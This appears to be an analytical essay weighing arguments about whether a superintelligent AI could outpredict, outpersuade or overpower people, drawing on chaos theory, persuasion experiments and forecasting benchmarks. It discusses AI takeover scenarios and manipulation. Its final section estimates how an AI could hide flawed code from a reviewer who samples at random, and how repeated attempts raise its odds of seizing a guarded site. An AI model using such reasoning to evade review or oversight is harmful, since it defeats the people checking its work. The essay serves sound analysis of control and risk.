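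Most contests with hidden information lie between these two. Backing the Stratego program Ataraxos against a champion, for example, was a good bet but not a certain one. Such bets are safer over many rounds. A player with a 60% chance of winning each independent round has about a 98% chance of winning most of 101 rounds. So a prediction that the stronger side will win can hold despite a good deal of luck, as long as that side has some advantage in each round. In matching pennies against a fair coin, it has no advantage in any round, so playing more rounds doesn't help.

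*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* illustrates the effect of skill with Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. It supposes that every 1,500 rating points triple the odds that a player's team will win. A top player's rating of 14,000 is eight of these steps above an average player's 2,000, which would make the odds 3⁸ (6,561) to 1. But eight steps are a huge gap in skill, and the essay claims that a slight one would be enough. If the AI were one step ahead, people would still win one game in four. The tripling also assumes a game in which skill can affect who wins.

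The essay is more convincing when it says that an AI doesn't have to be perfect, only better than the people who oppose it. Limits on prediction don't rule that out. If neither side can forecast the weather a month ahead, neither gains an advantage from it, and the result depends on what one side can do better than the other.

### Plans that depend on how people react

Heninger and Johnson object to the story of the boxed AI on the grounds that its plan will depend on something chaotic at some step. Suppose a plan needs ten people in succession to react as expected, and the AI is right about each of them with probability 0.9. The whole plan works 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the time. With thirty people, it works about 4% of the time. If the remaining errors come from noise that nobody can foresee, more thinking can't reduce them.

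This calculation assumes that the AI makes its remark and then does nothing more. If it can watch each person react and retry once after a failure, each step works 99% of the time and the ten-step plan works 90% of the time. These figures assume that the second attempt is as likely to work as the first and that the failure doesn't put anyone on their guard. The objection is therefore strong against a single remark with distant consequences, but much weaker against a campaign that the AI can adjust as it goes.

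A good planner would also avoid steps that depend on unpredictable reactions. One reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay remarked that someone with a trustworthy AI would ask it for plans that solve a problem without predicting unpredictable things. Heninger and Johnson accept much of this. On the AI Impacts page, they expect any intelligent designer to prefer plans with less chaos, because such plans are easier to make. They also concede that people can sometimes control chaos or engineer it out of a system, and that it is hard to prove that many complicated systems are chaotic.

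Other critics say that the argument from chaos would apply equally to people. If planning requires prediction, and chaotic systems are common and unpredictable, then neither a superintelligence nor a person can plan very well. But people have built cities and travelled to the moon. To avoid concluding that people plan badly, a defender has to add that people have already found most of the useful regularities in the world, leaving a superintelligence little to discover. That is hard to show, especially for anyone who expects science to keep progressing.

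The criticism is fair against anyone who infers from chaos in general that humanity would be safe. It does not affect the guard, who makes no claim about how much of the world is predictable. She has chosen one event that an AI can't predict, and it doesn't matter that people can't predict it either.

Heninger and Johnson suggest, more tentatively, that chaos in the brain would make people harder to manipulate. If an AI could copy someone's brain accurately enough, it could try thousands of messages on the copy and send the person the one that worked best. But if chaos soon made the copy stop matching the person, it would be little use for this, and the AI would have to rely on general rules about how people behave.

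They recognise that this argument may also seem to imply that people can't predict one another, which they do successfully every day. They answer that the relevant parts of the brain may not be chaotic at the time, and that even chaotic activity can have predictable statistics. They add that people understand others partly by putting their own, similar brains into a similar state. This might give a human observer an advantage over a machine, but it can't be the only way to predict people, since language models trained on records of human choices also predict them fairly well.

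Heninger and Johnson proposed, but had not carried out, a test that looks at the most effective brainwashing people have managed on one another. They guessed that a superintelligence might do better, but that the limit on how well brainwashing can work is fairly low. Experiments on AI persuasion now provide some evidence, although they test conversation rather than brainwashing.

### Long-term goals and lost positions

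The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that intelligence brings diminishing returns as goals become more distant, so an AI's advantage would shrink even if it could predict individual people well. Engineers can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, but a company's strategy for the next decade depends on many other people, and nobody can judge it with confidence until the company has tried it. They think that far enough into the future, the most sophisticated forecast is no better than a simple rule of thumb, and extra intelligence stops helping.

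Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at many technical tasks, including software engineering and hacking. But people could use such systems too, so they compare a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers to a firm run entirely by AI. They doubt that the second firm would have much of an advantage. They consider this conclusion more likely true than false, but don't claim to have proved it.

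Barak and Edelman's evidence includes the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors averaged 7.4 and economists 7.0, while members of parliament averaged 6.4, mayors 6.2 and the heads of the largest companies 6.7. They argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, and leaders don't. However, the scores show who gets these jobs, which is a poor guide to how well somebody far more intelligent would do them. AI Impacts adds that leaders may need other qualities, such as charisma, which companies weigh against intelligence when choosing leaders.

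Heninger and Johnson share much of Barak and Edelman's view of chaos, but doubt that people aided by narrow AI could compete effectively with a superintelligence. They think the argument shows that the difference in skill may be smaller than expected, but not that it is close to zero. Chess gives some reason to agree. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of a person and a program used to beat programs playing alone, but that no major tournament for such teams seems to have been held since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the person no longer contributes anything. They classify winning at chess as a short-term goal, so this doesn't refute them, but it does show that a partnership with a machine can stop being an advantage.

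One commenter objected that an AI would need to find only one long-term strategy that people can't match, whereas the essay's title implies that none exist.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel relies less on prediction. In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he imagines a chess opponent that is a hundred times smarter than a person but has only its king and pawns, and says even a mediocre player would beat it. In StarCraft, a computer game about building an army, he thinks a 30-second head start would probably let great human players win consistently. He also describes a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent has to defeat every nation. He compares it to a StarCraft match in which the agent starts with a single worker and humanity's bases already cover the map.

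Hoel reports no trials of either handicap, but the chess example alone shows that the more intelligent player doesn't always win. It also shows that the Stockfish argument assumes the stronger player starts from a position it can win.

Hoel's conclusion about humanity depends on whether an AI would start with so little. One reader replied that people might let AI systems make more and more of their decisions, until humanity was the side that could not win. AI already seems to have a stronger starting position than Hoel assumed. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and political campaigns reportedly use AI to talk with voters.

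Hoel also asks how an agent could conquer the world if it can't predict next week's weather. This argument is weaker, because Genghis Khan and Alexander the Great couldn't predict the weather either. Another reader, who mentioned both conquerors, noted that they began with vast resources.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who wrote the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, also focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan predicts that most future tasks will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. He and Kapoor also made two testable predictions in their essay. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events,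 especially people working in teams, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

### Persuading people on average

Barak and Edelman were also sceptical about persuasion. They observed that a large advantage in intelligence can be of little help in talking a child out of a toy or a dog out of a bone.

The most thorough test so far comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation and rated it again. A computer randomly assigned each participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, an AI that chatted about something non-political. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

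The human persuaders included the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control, and how much further the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
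|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI remained more persuasive than the debaters even after they were coached. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They then moved opinion by 9.7 points, which was 4.1 points less than the AI did. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive each person was, and found nobody who was reliably better than the AI.

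The AI's advantage came mainly from how much it could write. It replied in less than a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Under these limits, it also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This is only a correlation, but inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

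The AI did not need to predict anybody to do this. The researchers gave it the same instruction for every participant, to persuade by providing information. Among participants who opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to people, depending on the group. Someone who knew only the 48% figure could forecast quite accurately how many of a thousand such participants would switch sides. For any one of them, the best guess would be that they would not switch, and it would be right 52% of the time.

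Heninger and Johnson may therefore be right that the best way to persuade people doesn't involve simulating them. This is only slightly reassuring, because an AI trying to win a referendum needs to predict only how voters will respond on average.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. This comes closer to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because giving away money has a cost. But most people would not regard a small gift to charity as acting against their own interests, so the experiments leave the prediction largely untested.

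Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

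In the online discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay, a reader suggested that if an AI must keep intervening to hold someone to a chosen course, a nature retreat might end its influence. The follow-up's result is consistent with this, though ordinary forgetting would explain it without chaos in the brain. The result is less reassuring for people who talk to chatbots every day, because nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

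The participants were volunteers in paid online studies and didn't know their persuaders. A friend, or a stranger who can speak face to face, might do better against the AI than the debaters did. The guard's superiors might also be more careful about moving her than the participants were about a policy proposal or a pound.

### Forecasting public events

Forecasting tournaments come closer to testing prediction. The usual human standard is the superforecaster, someone whose predictions were consistently among the most accurate in earlier tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported results from the institute's own benchmark. The best AI system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

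Some of the questions come from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The institute considers the market questions a better test in some ways, because they often require judgement about events without a close precedent. Cassi's system was the first from a named developer to rank above the typical superforecaster on the market questions.

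The human side of this comparison is out of date, because superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute uses statistics to estimate how they would compare with today's AI systems. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the AI systems are being compared with people who stopped taking part two years ago. The company has an interest in the result, but the institute also acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable with time, and it plans a new round with superforecasters. The lead also changed quickly. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), superforecasters were still ahead on the market questions in April, by 80.3 to 75.8.

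In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) points out another weakness of the market questions. Forecasters on the benchmark receive the current market price, so they can do fairly well by repeating it. By 11 August 2026, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had done worse than the price, and none had reliably beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, so a tie between them may partly mean that both stayed near a price set by other people.

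Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, avoided the problem of old human forecasts by having people and bots answer the same questions at the same time. From January to April 2026, ten of its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The bots could not see the professionals' answers. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the bot team scored −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team scored −20.03.

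The people won narrowly, by a margin that could easily be luck. They were more accurate on 64% of the questions, but when the bots were more accurate, their margin was often larger. When Metaculus ranked everyone individually, nine of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot, though it warns that these rankings are less reliable than the team comparison.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says their predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already false or soon will be. For forecasting, "soon will be" is easier to defend. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, and so far the best systems have roughly drawn level. But the gap closed within about a year, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that a few top superforecasters are no longer confident of beating the bots.

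Machines may have drawn level with people because both are approaching a limit on how well anyone can forecast such events, which would support Barak and Edelman. Or machines may be on their way to overtaking people, which would support those who expect AI to have plenty of room for improvement. Results over the next few years should help to show which is happening, especially on questions with longer horizons. The Metaculus questions were about events at most a few months away.

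Even a large lead for the machines would be little evidence that they could predict the guard's next move. Tesla's deliveries combine the choices of many thousands of buyers, none of whom is trying to surprise a forecaster. Forecasters can also score well by giving accurate probabilities, even if they remain uncertain about every event. If the guard follows her atom, the best possible forecast would still be a 75% chance that she chooses the north.

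### Which conflicts resemble the guard's game

Inspections often resemble the guard's game, because one side must commit first and is worse off if it guesses wrong. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 pieces of computer code and a reviewer has time to check 100. If the system can predict which ones she will check, it can hide any number of flaws in the other 900. But if she picks them at random, a system that hides 20 flaws has only about a 12% chance of getting all of them past her.

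But a single flaw would escape 90% of the time, so the draw protects her much less if one flaw is enough to do serious harm. She also has to recognise a flaw when she sees it. That depends on what she knows, not on the draw, and the system may be able to persuade her that a flaw is harmless.

Choosing at random helps little in other conflicts. In a race to develop a weapon, the side that understands the physics better doesn't need to know which experiment the other will try next. In Hoel's StarCraft example, the head start decides the result. Tossing coins to choose their arguments wouldn't have helped the debaters, because the AI wasn't winning by anticipating them. They drew level only when the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages. People who want to limit an AI's influence may therefore get more from restricting its speed and access than from making themselves harder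 to predict.

A conflict with humanity as a whole would probably include contests of both kinds, and much would depend on which side could lose one and keep fighting. Suppose the guard keeps her usual odds and her opponent attacks the north every night, so that she stops each attack with probability 0.75. If a failed attack exposes the opponent and ends the conflict, it has a 25% chance of taking the site. If it can fail without consequences and try again, it has a 94% chance of taking the site at least once in ten nights, even though it never knows in advance where she will be.
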